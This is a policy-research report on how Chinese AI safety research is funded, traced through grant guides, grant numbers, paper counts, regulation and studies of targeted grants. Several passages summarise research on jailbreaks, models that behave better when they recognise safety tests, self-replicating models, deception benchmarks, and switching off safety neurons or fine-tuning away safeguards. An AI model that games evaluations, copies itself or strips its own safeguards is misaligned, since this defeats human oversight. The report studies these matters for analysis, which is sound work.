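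The same analysis shows that spending on dedicated programmes is a poor guide to total spending. NSF spent about 20 million dollars a year on special programmes for trustworthy AI, or 2.5% of the nearly 800 million it spent on all AI research. If 10–15% of the 800 million went to trustworthy AI, the total was four to six times what the special programmes spent. Applying that ratio to NSFC's 6 million yuan a year would give 24 to 36 million, far below the 214 million estimated from Guangdong's titles. American programme managers may reserve more money for such work than Chinese ones do, or the Guangdong estimate may be too high.

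The American figures are also old. The sample ends in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release, so it can't include grants prompted by chatbots. NSF still funds such work. The Russian technology site iXBT (2026) reports that NSF recently gave Indiana University $1.18 million to find weaknesses such as backdoors in the open AI models that scientists use. This one grant can't show whether the share going to safety has risen or fallen.

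The British effort is easier to compare with the 2024 NSFC call because it also names alignment. The Alignment Project, led by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), has raised 27 million pounds from governments, companies and foundations, including 5.6 million from OpenAI. More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied to its first round, which funded 60 projects, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The success rate was therefore at most 7.5%, compared with about 12% for NSFC's General Program in 2025.

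At about nine yuan to the pound, 27 million pounds is 243 million yuan, or 28 times the estimated 8.75 million for safety in the 2024 call. The purposes also differ, as the British-led money goes to keeping AI under human control, while NSFC's three directions also cover copyright and fake images. The Alignment Project is no longer a good measure of British spending. In October 2026 the government announced about 600 million pounds, mostly for protection against threats linked to AI, including an extra 120 million for AISI, according to UA.News' *英国宣布投入6亿英镑防范人工智能威胁*. Only some of this is for safety research, since the biggest part is for biosecurity and some goes to robotics companies and chip design.

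### A minimum share of 10%

Some Chinese experts have proposed a minimum level of funding for AI safety, and one suggested figure is 10%. The subject is still under discussion. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered AI safety funding, among other topics, in Brief #30 on 15 October 2026.

A rule like this depends on the total to which it applies. Some Chinese calls already pass a 10% test if safety directions stand in for money:

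| Programme | Share for safety |
|---|---|
| NSFC call on generative AI, 2023 | 17–33% of directions |
| NSFC call on data science and AI, 2024 | 25% of directions |
| NSFC plan on explainable AI, 2022–26 | about 11% of planned money |
| Shanghai call on large models, 2025 | 11% of directions |
| Major project on AI, first batch of 2026 | 7% of projects |

The calls in the table aren't typical, since most were included because they mention safety. The plan on explainable AI meets the minimum only on average, as safety's share was 25% in 2022 and zero in 2026. A minimum applied to each call, rather than to the whole plan, would have required NSFC to add a safety direction in 2026.

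The definition of safety research matters just as much. A funder short of its target could count projects on filtering political content, or describe an ordinary accuracy project as "trustworthy". The hallucination tools in the major project are useful to scientists, but they wouldn't help anyone control a model that resists correction. A minimum without a list of eligible topics could raise the reported share without leading to any new research.

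The cost for NSFC would be modest. If AI receives 5% of the 2026 grant budget, 10% of AI's share is about 209 million yuan a year. NSFC may already spend that much, based on the broad count from Guangdong's titles. If the count includes only calls that mention safety, NSFC would have to spend about 35 times as much as it does now.

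## From project guides to published papers

The guides show which research officials wanted, and the papers show what researchers produced. Funding acknowledgements are the main way to connect the two.

### What a grant number reveals

Most of the characters in an NSFC grant number have a meaning. In 62376XXX, the first 6 stands for the information sciences department, 23 for the 2023 round, and 7 for a General Program grant, the standard grant for established researchers. The second 6 stands for application code F06, artificial intelligence, and XXX is a serial number. In 62302XXX, the 0 stands for a grant from the Young Scientists Fund and the 2 after it for F02, computer science. A reader can therefore tell from the number which field's reviewers judged a proposal.

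Numbers from other programmes reveal less:

| Form of the number | Programme | What the number shows |
|---|---|---|
| 62376XXX | NSFC yearly round, information sciences | Year, type of grant, field |
| Begins with 9 | NSFC major research plans | Year and plan |
| Begins with U | NSFC joint funds, run with a province or company | Year |
| 2022YFB… | National key R&D programme | Year and a broad area of research |
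| 2020AAA… or 2022ZD01… | National major project on AI | Year |

A grant's year helps show how its original proposal relates to later papers. A General Program grant from the 2021 round pays for research from January 2022 to December 2025. The holder submitted the proposal in March 2021, about 20 months before ChatGPT appeared. If a 2025 paper on tricking chatbots names this grant, the proposal can't have described that particular study. The researcher may have moved to chatbots from attacks on image classifiers, a natural step, or from an unrelated topic. Only the grant's title and completion report can show which.

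Titles also don't reliably show which call a grant came from. Under the key R&D programme, several institutions share one project, and a paper from one of them may cover a small part of the work described in the guide.

Other researchers already use acknowledgements as evidence. The Human Rights Foundation's *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) reports that two Chinese laboratories have written roughly 3,000 papers with overseas colleagues since 2020, and that the papers repeatedly acknowledge US and British government funding. The laboratories are Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The foundation is an advocacy group and presents the pattern as a scandal. The acknowledgements show that Western public money supported work on papers the laboratories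 co-wrote, but not that the laboratories received any of it, because a British grant on a joint paper may have paid only for the British author's time.

### Where acknowledgements mislead

Many papers name several grants, so the number of papers attributed to one type of grant depends on how credit is split. Suppose 60 papers on AI safety each acknowledge three grants, only one of which was for safety. The safety grants are credited with 60 papers if every grant gets credit for the whole paper, or 20 if the credit is split equally. Neither figure is right if the safety grant paid for most of the computing and the others for a conference trip.

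Grant holders also have a reason to credit their grants for papers only loosely related to them, because papers help to show that a project has succeeded. A professor with a grant on image compression may add the grant number to a student's paper on chatbots, and a link this weak is hard to prove or disprove.

Errors in the other direction are just as common. Many AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so authors remove the acknowledgements from the submitted version because a grant number could identify them. If they post that version online before peer review, as a preprint, it has no funding line, though the published version may have one. A researcher whose salary comes from a laboratory with its own budget, such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory, may have no competitive grant to name.

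These errors can cancel out in a total and still make individual links wrong. If 40 of 100 safety papers relied on a safety grant and 80% of those 40 name it, an observer finds 32 of them. If 15% of the other 60 name a safety grant that had little to do with the work, the observer counts nine more. The total of 41 is close to the true 40, but nine of the links are false and eight real ones are missing. Acknowledgements are therefore more reliable for comparing programmes than for proving that a particular call led to a particular paper.

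Research published only in Chinese is easy to miss. Chinese journals usually print the grants on an article's first page, but databases built around English-language conferences and preprints leave out many of these journals. This gap matters most for topics such as legislation for trustworthy AI, where the science ministry wanted survey reports and draft laws, and for work on online opinion in China. Some research never becomes a paper. The notes for the Cognitive Revolution podcast's *Nathan Goes to China* (2026) describe a talk, given near Shanghai's World AI Conference, on confining a model's dangerous abilities to parts that engineers can switch off. The show's team searched in English and Chinese and found no written version.

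### Nine recent papers and the guides' priorities

The table compares nine papers with the themes of robustness, controllability and content security. The papers are examples rather than a representative sample. Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, picked eight, mostly to show that Chinese safety research resembles Western work, so they lean towards subjects that Western researchers care about. The ninth comes from *AI Safety in China #20*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The last column compares only subjects and doesn't show who funded each paper.

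| Paper | Date | Priority | Closest request in a guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study of multimodal reasoning models | 2025 | Robustness | NSFC, 2023 and 2024: alignment that resists attack, red-teaming |
| *When Alignment Fails* | November 2025 | Robustness | NSFC, 2024: security of agents |
| *STRONG-VLA* | April 2026 | Robustness | Shanghai, 2025: robots that handle objects |
| *R²AI* | September 2025 | Robustness, broadly | None specific |
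| *Frontier AI Systems Have Surpassed the Self-Replicating Red Line* | December 2024 | Controllability | None |
| *Evaluation Faking* | May 2025 | Controllability | NSFC, 2023: automatic evaluation, loosely |
| *DeceptionBench* | October 2025 | Controllability | None |
| *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* | March 2026 | Controllability | NSFC, 2024: value and ethics alignment |
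| *SafeSeek* | March 2026 | Controllability | NSFC, 2024: analysis of neurons |

**Robustness** is the easiest priority to trace from project guide to published paper. Multimodal models accept pictures as well as text, and reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The 2025 study found that models that do both are more vulnerable to unsafe requests and jailbreaks (rewordings that get around a model's safety training) than multimodal models that don't reason. NSFC's 2023 call listed better reasoning as a goal in the same sentence as alignment that withstands strong attacks. If the finding holds widely, a team that improves a model's reasoning may weaken its alignment.

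*When Alignment Fails* and *STRONG-VLA* are about models that control robots. Such a model takes in a camera picture and a command, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and produces movements. An attacker can interfere with either input, by placing a sticker in view or rewording the command, so there is more to attack than in an image classifier. A robot may resist each change separately but fail when both occur together, so a worst-case test has to cover both inputs at once. *When Alignment Fails* studies attacks, and *STRONG-VLA*, which came out about five months later, tries to fix the weakness. The Shanghai call was for robots that can handle objects, and it listed robustness as an aid to performance without mentioning attackers.

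*R²AI* follows the wording of the guides less closely. The goal in its title is "resistant and resilient" AI, and it cites a Western research agenda on AI with safety guarantees. The last author, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory and, according to ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem*, chairs the working group on AI safety in TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards. Given his position, the paper may reflect the views of people who advise the state more than it reflects any particular call.

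**Controllability** gives a more mixed result. Several of the papers examine whether models already escape the limits that people set. The 2024 paper on self-replication refers in its title to a red line, meaning that an AI system copies itself without human help. This red line comes from a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and foreign scientists agreed on five things AI must not do, including autonomous replication, according to Concordia AI's review of that year. Nine months later, the paper claimed that models had crossed the line. No research direction in the guides described above calls for such a test.

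*Evaluation Faking* concerns models that behave better when they recognise a safety test. The effect can be worked out from three quantities: how often the model recognises a test, and how often it answers safely in each case. Suppose it recognises 60% of tests, answers safely 95% of the time when it does and 80% of the time when it doesn't. The test result is

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.89.

If real users' requests never look like tests, the true failure rate is 20%, not the measured 11%. In 2023, NSFC asked for automatic ways to score harmlessness, but a better judge wouldn't fix this problem, because the result can be too optimistic even if the judge scores every answer correctly. *DeceptionBench* approaches a related problem by testing for deceptive behaviour in realistic scenarios.

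The two interpretability papers of March 2026 come closest to a funded direction. *Mechanistic Origin of Moral Indifference in Language Models* starts from the difference between a model that merely complies on the surface and one whose internal workings fit the values it was taught. *SafeSeek* looks for "safety circuits", the parts of a network responsible for safe behaviour. A common way to find them is to switch off a component and measure the change:

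effect of the component = P(model refuses) − P(model refuses with the component off).

If refusals of harmful requests fall from 95% to 20% when engineers switch off 2% of the neurons, those neurons probably matter for safety. They are also an obvious target, since someone with a copy of the model could switch them off. NSFC asked for research on reverse-engineering neurons in its 2024 call, and projects under that call run until the end of 2026, so the timing is consistent with such work being funded under it.

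**Content security** has no paper in the table. Labenz's choice explains part of this, because filtering political text has no obvious Western counterpart. There is older work on less political parts of the subject. For example, Concordia AI's spring 2024 report mentions a team, including researchers from the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, that tested whether language models can detect deepfakes.

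Other content research, such as the network-dismantling algorithms in the 2022 key R&D guide, may be hard to recognise. A paper on one of these algorithms could present it as pure network science, with examples from power grids or epidemics, and never mention rumours. Its funding acknowledgement might then be the only sign of the original purpose.

Companies do much of the remaining work, and it is recorded in government filings. Since 2023, developers have had to register public chatbots and image generators with the government after a safety assessment, which tests the model with a bank of questions on matters such as core socialist values and discrimination. Concordia AI counted 238 registrations in 2024 and 302 in total by the end of that year. Each registration required somebody to test a model's content and correct it, but companies have little reason to publish how they did so.

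### Concordia AI's count of safety papers

Concordia AI keeps the best-known database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety. It covers large models and AI for scientific research, and includes preprints and papers to which Chinese authors contributed substantially. To keep the boundaries clear, Concordia AI excludes studies of smaller models, even those about safety.

| Period | Papers a month | Key research groups |
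|---|---|---|
| About April to October 2023 | 6 | 13, under a looser rule |
| About November 2023 to April 2024 | nearly 15 | 11 |
| 2024 as a whole | about 18 | 24 in December |
| June 2025 | about 36 | Not stated |
| April 2026 | 57 | 28 |

The last two rows come from Concordia AI's 2026 report, released on 14 July, as summarised in EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). EconoTimes notes that the figures measure published research, not funding.

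Concordia AI's later review put the 2023 average at roughly seven papers a month, and output in April 2026 was about eight times that. Labenz describes a rise from "a couple of papers a month" to between 50 and 60, more than tenfold. His increase is larger because his starting figure is lower than Concordia AI's; his 2026 figure matches the report's.

The rise since June 2025 is less certain than the long-term trend if the report compares two single months. Counts of independent events vary by roughly their square root, so the difference of 21 papers has a standard error of about

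√(36 + 57) ≈ 9.6,

and is 2.2 times that large. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide about 3% of the time. Papers also bunch around conference deadlines, which makes single months vary more than the formula assumes. A comparison of yearly totals would be better. Still, 36 is double the 2024 average, and 57 is more than triple, so seasonal variation can't account for most of the growth.

Growing interest in safety is only one possible cause of the increase. Chinese researchers are publishing more on large models in general, and every new model gives them something to test. The database also includes papers that study attacks on frontier models, whether or not the researchers consider their work safety research. In 2024 Concordia AI thought the steady monthly rate might mean that interest had levelled off, but given the 2025 and 2026 figures, that reading is now out of date.

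Comparisons with other countries are rougher still. Labenz estimates that American and other English-speaking researchers publish between 50 and a few hundred papers a month. The range is so wide that China's output could equal theirs or be a small fraction of it.

### The topics and the groups behind them

Concordia AI sorts its papers into several research directions:

- Alignment is about controlling what AI systems tend to do and making it beneficial to society.
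- Robustness is about withstanding outside disturbance, including attacks.
- Systemic safety covers wider risks, such as cyberattacks, scientific misuse, deepfakes and watermarking.
- Monitoring covers tests for dangerous abilities, research into a model's internal workings, and smaller subjects such as hidden backdoors.

Alignment was the largest research direction in the spring 2024 report, and alignment and robustness together still dominated at the end of that year. Interpretability had a small share, which grew during 2024 as researchers began using it to monitor and correct models.

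These categories are broader than the guides' terms. "Alignment" in the database includes unlearning (removing certain knowledge or habits from a trained model without retraining it from scratch), agents that follow social norms, and a library of safety rules that a program combines with users' requests. NSFC's 2023 direction on alignment was mostly about making a model harmless, useful and resistant to attack. The database also counts some work on agents as alignment and some as robustness, so its shares can't be matched one for one with the number of directions in a guide.

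Concordia AI also noticed that by spring 2024, evaluations were paying more attention to dangers such as power-seeking and chemical or biological misuse, and focusing less exclusively on toxicity, bias and content security. OpenEval, a test from Tianjin University, includes questions on whether a model seeks power, is aware of itself or would cooperate with other AI systems. Meanwhile, several industry associations set up projects on AI *anquan* that were mainly about content and data, so academic and industrial work under the same term was diverging.

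In the 2026 report, 20 of the 28 key groups (71%) are at universities. The Shanghai AI Laboratory accounts for one paper in ten, which would be roughly six papers in April 2026.

Concordia AI's definition of a key group affects this result. In 2024 it counted a group if at least one member had three papers as one of the last two or three authors, who have usually guided the research. A professor with many students reaches three papers sooner than a company engineer who publishes once a year. The rule can also inflate growth. If Concordia AI applied the threshold to its whole database, which covered about 13 months in spring 2024 and 20 months by December, a group publishing two papers a year would have failed the first time and passed the second without publishing any faster. This may explain some of the increase from 11 groups to 24.

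Since then the number of key groups has grown by a sixth, while monthly output has tripled. If Concordia AI kept the same rule, either the established groups must be publishing far more or many papers now come from people outside them. Which explanation is right matters to funders, because a funding call open only to professors with a record of results suits the established groups and may pass over newcomers.

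Because universities do a large share of the safety work in China, funding acknowledgements should be a better guide there than in the United States, where companies and non-profit organisations do much of it. Labenz says the researchers he met in China were on ordinary academic career tracks. Researchers on those tracks depend on competitive grants and need to report papers as results of those grants. Tsinghua University added another centre in July 2026, an AI safety hub in its College of AI, whose speakers named research centres in Berkeley and London as models.

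Companies were a growing minority by the end of 2024, when Concordia AI counted five private groups, up from two in May. Their papers may list no grant number, so tracing funding through acknowledgements would understate their contribution and overstate the state's.

### Guides and papers compared

The available breakdown by topic is mostly from 2024, so it can't show how researchers responded to the guides of 2025 and 2026. It matches earlier guides closely on some subjects and poorly on others.

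| Subject | In the guides | Among the papers |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness and attacks | NSFC 2022–24, key R&D programme 2021–22 | One of the two main directions |
| Alignment | NSFC 2023 and 2024 | Largest direction in spring 2024 |
| Safety of agents | NSFC 2024 | 17 titles in 2024 contain "agent" |
| Explaining how models work | NSFC 2022–25 | Few papers on frontier models, but growing |
| Detecting and marking generated content | NSFC 2024, Shanghai 2025 | Several papers |
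| Rumours, recommendations and public opinion | Key R&D programme 2022–23 | Mostly outside the database |
| Law for trustworthy AI | Major project on AI 2022 | Outside the database |
| Unlearning and harmful retraining | None | Several papers |
| Misuse in chemistry and biology | None | Several papers |
| Self-replication and deception | None | Several papers |

Robustness and alignment are strong in both columns, and agents are a growing third subject. At 18 papers a month, the 17 titles on agents make up about 8% of the year's output, and they appeared too early to have been funded by NSFC's November 2024 call. The standards committee TC260 has since covered agents in a 90-page report that sorts the risks by an agent's abilities, such as perception and planning, according to *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. NSFC had divided the subject in much the same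 way.

Explainability seems to be the clearest case of funding without matching papers, since NSFC named a whole major research plan after it. Much of the gap comes from Concordia AI's database, which excludes work on smaller models. Concordia AI notes that interpretability research often uses such models. A researcher with a fostering project of 800,000 yuan has good reason to study a small network, because studying its inner workings requires running it many times and recording what each part does. The resulting work may be what NSFC asked for and still not be counted. Some of the plan's explainable models also serve a single scientific purpose and were never meant to make general AI safer.

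A better test would count papers on models of all sizes and group them by the grants they name. For explainability, this would take little more than searching for papers that acknowledge the plan's grants and reading each one. The same method would work for the two cybersecurity topics from 2021 and 2022 on weaknesses in AI models, because researchers normally publish the kinds of attacks, defences and evaluations those topics required. It would work less well for recommendation algorithms, where a team's main product was a monitoring system for officials.

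Some published papers cover subjects that have no direction of their own in the guides described above. These gaps are harder to interpret, because a broadly worded direction on alignment or robustness could cover some of the subjects. For example, Concordia AI lists two studies from 2024 on preventing malicious fine-tuning, in which someone trains a downloaded model further to remove its safeguards. This danger is especially relevant in China, where leading developers release models for anyone to download. Other examples are papers that measured the risks of language models in chemistry and of agents in science.

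Researchers can also fund such work by applying in NSFC's yearly round, using a university budget or working with colleagues who have foreign grants. Three of the papers on scientific misuse were international collaborations, and another came partly from Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. State institutions also do some of this work themselves. *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank tested coding models and found that most lacked sufficient safeguards against use in cyberattacks.

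## Whether the grants change what researchers study

Robustness and alignment are prominent in both the project guides and Chinese safety papers. This overlap could exist even if the grants had no effect, for instance if ChatGPT's release in November 2022 drew officials and researchers to the same questions. Measuring a funding call's effect would require knowing what researchers would have studied without it, which nobody can observe. But one can check whether the dates, topics and sums of money fit other explanations better.

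### Safety papers before the December 2023 call

Scientists can argue for their own subjects when NSFC consults them on its yearly guide. If NSFC draws up its special calls in a similar way, papers on a subject would appear before the guide included it.

The dates fit this account for alignment, since Chinese researchers were publishing on it before NSFC's request in December 2023. Concordia AI counted about six Chinese papers a month on the safety of large models between April and October of that year. In July, Peking University researchers released BeaverTails, a dataset of model answers that people rated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. In August, researchers from Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, reported that GPT-4 would often answer harmful requests written in cipher. NSFC's December request was for alignment that withstands strong attacks.

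Monthly output was more than twice as high from November 2023 to April 2024, but the first projects under the call started only in March 2024, so they could have produced hardly any of the extra papers.

The grants were also too few to explain much of the later growth. If two of the six projects were on safety and each produced five papers in its one year, they would have produced 10 papers, when Chinese researchers were publishing about 216 a year. If four projects under the 2024 call each produced five papers a year, they would account for 20 of roughly 430 a year at the June 2025 rate. Both shares are under 5%, even if the teams would have written none of these papers without the grants.

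Earlier NSFC money may have mattered more. A professor with a 2021 grant to study attacks on image classifiers already had the students and methods to study attacks on chatbots in 2023. In that case, the foundation helped create the field through its annual grants without planning to.

### Rules and state tests

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023, four months before NSFC's call. To pass the required safety assessment, a chatbot company needs test questions, filters and people who can build them, whether or not anyone funds the research.

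The official AI safety governance frameworks are less binding but cover dangers that the funding guides leave out. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a September 2026 Reuters report in The Straits Times, describes the first framework, published in September 2024 under the internet regulator's guidance. The framework's drafters couldn't rule out that future AI might obtain outside resources, copy itself and seek power. Chinese researchers published their paper on self-replicating models three months after the framework. But scientists meeting in Beijing had already named self-replication as a red line in March 2024, so here too the officials may have followed the scientists.

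State testing gives developers a more direct reason to pay for safety work. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry, has run a safety benchmark since April 2024. According to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, the July 2025 round covered 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu. CAICT rated two high risk, nine medium risk, three low risk and one "controllable" risk. In 2026 it invited companies to register their models for tests in June and July, with certificates and published results to follow.

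Tests like these also raise research questions. CAICT and the financial technology company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model touched on sensitive categories, which a filter that checks only the final answer would miss. CAICT called this a new kind of content security risk. Anyone who wants to sell such a model in China has a reason to study it.

In July 2026 another institute under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a further benchmark. It will cover content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, according to Chen (2026) in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*. Three of these six subjects are also the main safety themes of the funding guides.

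| Date | Rules, frameworks and state tests | Calls for research |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Interim rules on generative AI take effect | |
| December 2023 | | NSFC's call on generative AI |
| April 2024 | CAICT starts its benchmark | |
| August 2024 | | A security company's fund for university researchers |
| September 2024 | First safety governance framework | |
| November 2024 | | NSFC's call on data science and AI |
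| September 2025 | Expanded framework | |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | |
| July 2026 | Industry ministry institute recruits for a new benchmark | |

The number of papers kept increasing in 2025 and 2026, when regulators were issuing new documents but NSFC seems to have published no safety call comparable to its 2024 one. This suggests that regulation explains the increase better than grants do, though projects from the 2024 call were still running.

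Regulation explains the university work less well. A professor needs no registration to publish a paper on jailbreaks, and most of the leading groups are at universities. The published papers also contain almost nothing on content security, the subject the rules regulate most strictly. Regulation probably affects universities mostly through contracts with companies and invitations from testing bodies.

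### Cheap experiments and company contracts

Attacks and benchmarks cost little. Suppose a student writes 1,500 harmful requests and sends each one to three models. If a request and its answer come to 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and the developer charges 10 yuan per million tokens, the bill is

1,500 × 3 × 1,000 × 10 / 1,000,000 = 45 yuan.

Trying 100 rewordings of every request would raise the cost to 4,500 yuan, still far less than the cost of the student's time. Some attacks need only one sentence. According to ChinAI, Peking University researchers sent R1 into endless reasoning with a short phrase about the distance between two paths in a tree.

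Such results also suit the main AI conferences. A new attack gives a clear number to report, and NeurIPS, one of the largest, has had a separate track for datasets and benchmarks since 2021.

Researchers publish attacks and tests even where no funding guide lists them, for example on deceptive behaviour and on misuse in chemistry. This is consistent with cost and custom driving their choice of topic. Those two factors would also help explain why few papers study the inner workings of the largest models, since that work needs more computing power and full access to the model.

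Chinese universities used to pay researchers cash bonuses for journal papers. *Publish or impoverish* (2017), a study of these bonuses between 1999 and 2016, notes that they may have led researchers to prefer fast work to long-term projects. In 2020 the education and science ministries told universities to stop tying bonuses to individual papers, but a lecturer who needs publications soon still has reason to choose a benchmark that takes three months over theoretical work that takes three years.

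Companies pay for some of this research. The China Computer Federation (CCF), a learned society that also ranks conferences, runs a fund with the security company NSFOCUS. CCF (2024) offered university researchers at least 80,000 yuan (about 11,000 dollars) each for one-year projects on 23 topics. For the topic on large models, CCF asks for, among other things, a detector that separates jailbreaks from normal requests in at least five languages, and a filter for harmful content. The filter must recognise questions about guns and drugs, politically sensitive questions, and material that harms the country's sovereignty or image.

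Each of this topic's four parts requires a joint paper at a venue that CCF ranks B or higher, so the same contract serves a company that has to satisfy the censors and a professor who needs a conference paper. The guide came out three months before NSFC asked for red-teaming and alignment in its 2024 call, so the company's request can't have been a response to that call.

The fund is small, however. Funding one project on each of its 23 topics at the minimum rate would cost 1.84 million yuan, and only three of those topics concern weaknesses in AI models. Company laboratories such as ByteDance's alignment team have much more to spend, but that team started only in October 2026.

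### Old work under new names

A researcher can also win a grant without changing what she studies. For example, a professor who has spent years building classifiers for abusive comments might apply in January 2024 for funding to build the next version, describing it as a tool for aligning language models with human values. The description may be honest, since such a classifier can help train a model, but NSFC would be paying for work she would have done anyway.

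NSFC's procedures make it easy for researchers to describe their existing work in the guide's language. Reviewers judge whether a project is feasible, and preliminary results are the best evidence of that. Applicants to the 2023 call had only about a month between the guide's release and the deadline. NSFC also penalizes researchers for changing direction, which protects the guide's priorities only if the project plan really adopts them. Otherwise, the penalties discourage researchers from leaving their old work.

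It is hard to measure how common this problem is in China because NSFC publishes completion reports but not proposals. The problem also arises in other countries, where economists have had better data.

### Targeted grants in the United States and Sweden

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls for grant proposals from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research. A typical call set aside 2 to 3 million dollars for a narrow topic such as childhood brain tumours.

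Grant winners and losers normally differ in ability, so simply comparing them would be misleading. Myers isolated the effect of the grant by comparing NIH applicants whose proposals were equally good but had different chances of funding. Specialist panels review proposals by scientific subject, but the proposals then compete for money within the institute that covers the disease, as Myers explains in the article's online appendix. A proposal's chances therefore depend partly on how much money its institute has that year.

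Myers (2019) reports in *Scientist led or mission oriented* that grant winners published more than losing applicants and that their papers were closer to the call's objectives, but both differences faded after four to five years. He also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate the price of steering their research. A scientist would want to expect about $4 million to change direction by 30%, which is more than NIH awards under any of its common grants.

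Whether researchers applied for a grant depended far more on how similar the call was to their earlier work than on the amount offered. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call raised the chance of applying roughly 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile did. Most applicants were therefore already working close to the topic.

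Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, asked a similar question about 21 targeted calls from the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018. The calls drew 1,234 applications, of which 152 won. An algorithm learned 200 topics from the scientists' titles and abstracts, and the researchers used these to score how closely each scientist's papers resembled the call. They matched applicants with comparable scientists who hadn't applied and calculated

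effect = (applicants after − applicants before) − (non-applicants after − non-applicants before).

Comparing applicants with non-applicants removes changes that affected the whole field, such as a fashion for machine learning. In the five years after a funding call, applicants moved towards its topic by 12.3% of a standard deviation more than non-applicants. If the scores follow a bell curve, this small shift would take a scientist from the middle of the field to about the 55th percentile.

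The rejected applicants moved almost as far, by 11.6%, and winners didn't move significantly more. Mancuso and Broström conclude that calls for proposals change research mainly through the act of applying. Writing a proposal gives scientists ideas and contacts, and many rejected applicants get funding elsewhere. If winners and losers moved equally, rejected applications accounted for 88% of the total shift.

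Mancuso and Broström acknowledge that some applicants may have had unpublished work on the topic under way before the call, though they expect this to be less common with targeted calls. The scores also depend on wording, so part of the effect could come from scientists adopting the call's vocabulary in their abstracts without changing what they study. With only 152 winning applications, the study could also have been too small to detect a modest effect of the money itself.

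The American and Swedish results differ on whether winning a grant changes what researchers study. Mancuso and Broström suggest that the difference may come from the field, the funder or Myers's measure of similarity, which works only in the life sciences. They also suspect that Swedish grant holders faced little pressure to stick to the call for proposals.

The design of a grant seems to matter less than the choice of topic. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, asked US professors how a hypothetical grant would change their work, and varied its size and length at random. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks. Realistic changes of 15–30% in size or length changed the chance of choosing a given strategy by just 1 to 2 percentage points. They conclude that grant design mostly affects who applies.

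### How far the findings carry over to China

None of these studies is about AI safety. The closest is of a Swedish funding call on cybersecurity, which had only 31 applicants in the final sample.

The price in Myers's study, four million dollars, doesn't apply directly to Chinese AI research. It is about 57 times an NSFC grant under the 2023 call, and 10 to 14 times the average planned for 2024. Biomedical scientists change subject slowly because they may need new equipment, animals or patients, whereas a computer scientist who has attacked image classifiers can try the same ideas on a chatbot within weeks. Chinese salaries and research costs are also lower. Redirecting Chinese AI researchers therefore probably costs much less than Myers's figure, though nobody can calculate the price from his data.

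The finding that calls mostly attract people already close to the topic is more likely to hold, especially for the 2023 call, which had a short deadline and required a senior title.

Because of NSFC's penalties, grant holders in China may face more pressure to keep their promises than those in Sweden. Winning a grant might therefore change what Chinese researchers study more than it did in Sweden, if they promised to study something new.

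### Why a small call could still matter

Chinese universities commonly count NSFC grants, along with papers, in hiring and promotion, though the weight varies from place to place. Many young lecturers have "up or out" contracts (非升即走), under which they must win promotion within about six years or leave. They therefore have good reason to choose topics that reviewers will fund, even if the grant is small. NIH grants also help American scientists' careers, so Myers's estimates already include some of this effect.

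But young lecturers couldn't lead projects under the 2023 call. If the call influenced them, it did so by signalling that NSFC considers value alignment a proper research subject. A lecturer who feared that reviewers would find alignment too speculative or too political could cite the foundation's own guide when applying in the next yearly round. Reviewers might also judge such proposals more kindly. Ning Ding's 2024 grant for the alignment of foundation models fits this account, but he could have chosen the subject without the call.

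The Swedish study somewhat supports the signalling argument, because the call there seemed to affect people who never received its money. The audience is larger in China, where NSFC awarded tens of thousands of early-career grants in 2026. If the Chinese call led even a few dozen applicants for those grants to choose safety, that would have had more effect than the call's own six grants.

Fu Jie said in 2024 that safety work doesn't necessarily bring career rewards, which counts against a strong version of this argument. The timing of the first papers also counts against it, because many groups chose the subject before the foundation had signalled anything. The signal may have mattered most to people outside these groups, who would have entered the field from 2024 on.

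### Data that could separate the explanations

NSFC could settle much of this by giving researchers its records of rejected applications, as the Swedish foundation did and as NIH did for Myers. The fairest comparison is between applicants just above and just below the funding line, because the result can depend on which rejected applicants are compared with the winners. *A Meta-evaluation of Scientific Research Proposals* (Bornmann, Leydesdorff and Van den Besselaar, 2009) covers more than 1,300 applications in the life and social sciences. Winners did better on average than all rejected applicants, but the best rejected applicants had a higher citation impact than the winners.

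Comparing winners with people who never applied is worse. *Political Hegemony, Imitation Isomorphism, and Project Familiarity* (2024) points out that many academics don't apply because of teaching or family duties, so they differ from grant holders in ways that publication records don't show.

The two special calls are too small for such a study. In a simple comparison with an 80% chance of detecting a shift as small as the Swedish one, each group would need

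2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.123² ≈ 1,040 people.

The two calls together planned at most 21 projects. Detecting even a shift four times as large would take about 65 people in each group. Researchers would have to use the yearly round instead and check whether safety proposals under codes F02 and F06 became more common or more successful after December 2023, relative to proposals on other subjects.

To detect whether applicants have merely relabelled existing work, an analyst would need their proposals. The analyst could compare each proposal with the applicant's earlier papers, then look at which datasets the later papers use and what they cite, since an author who has changed only her vocabulary will keep citing the same literature.

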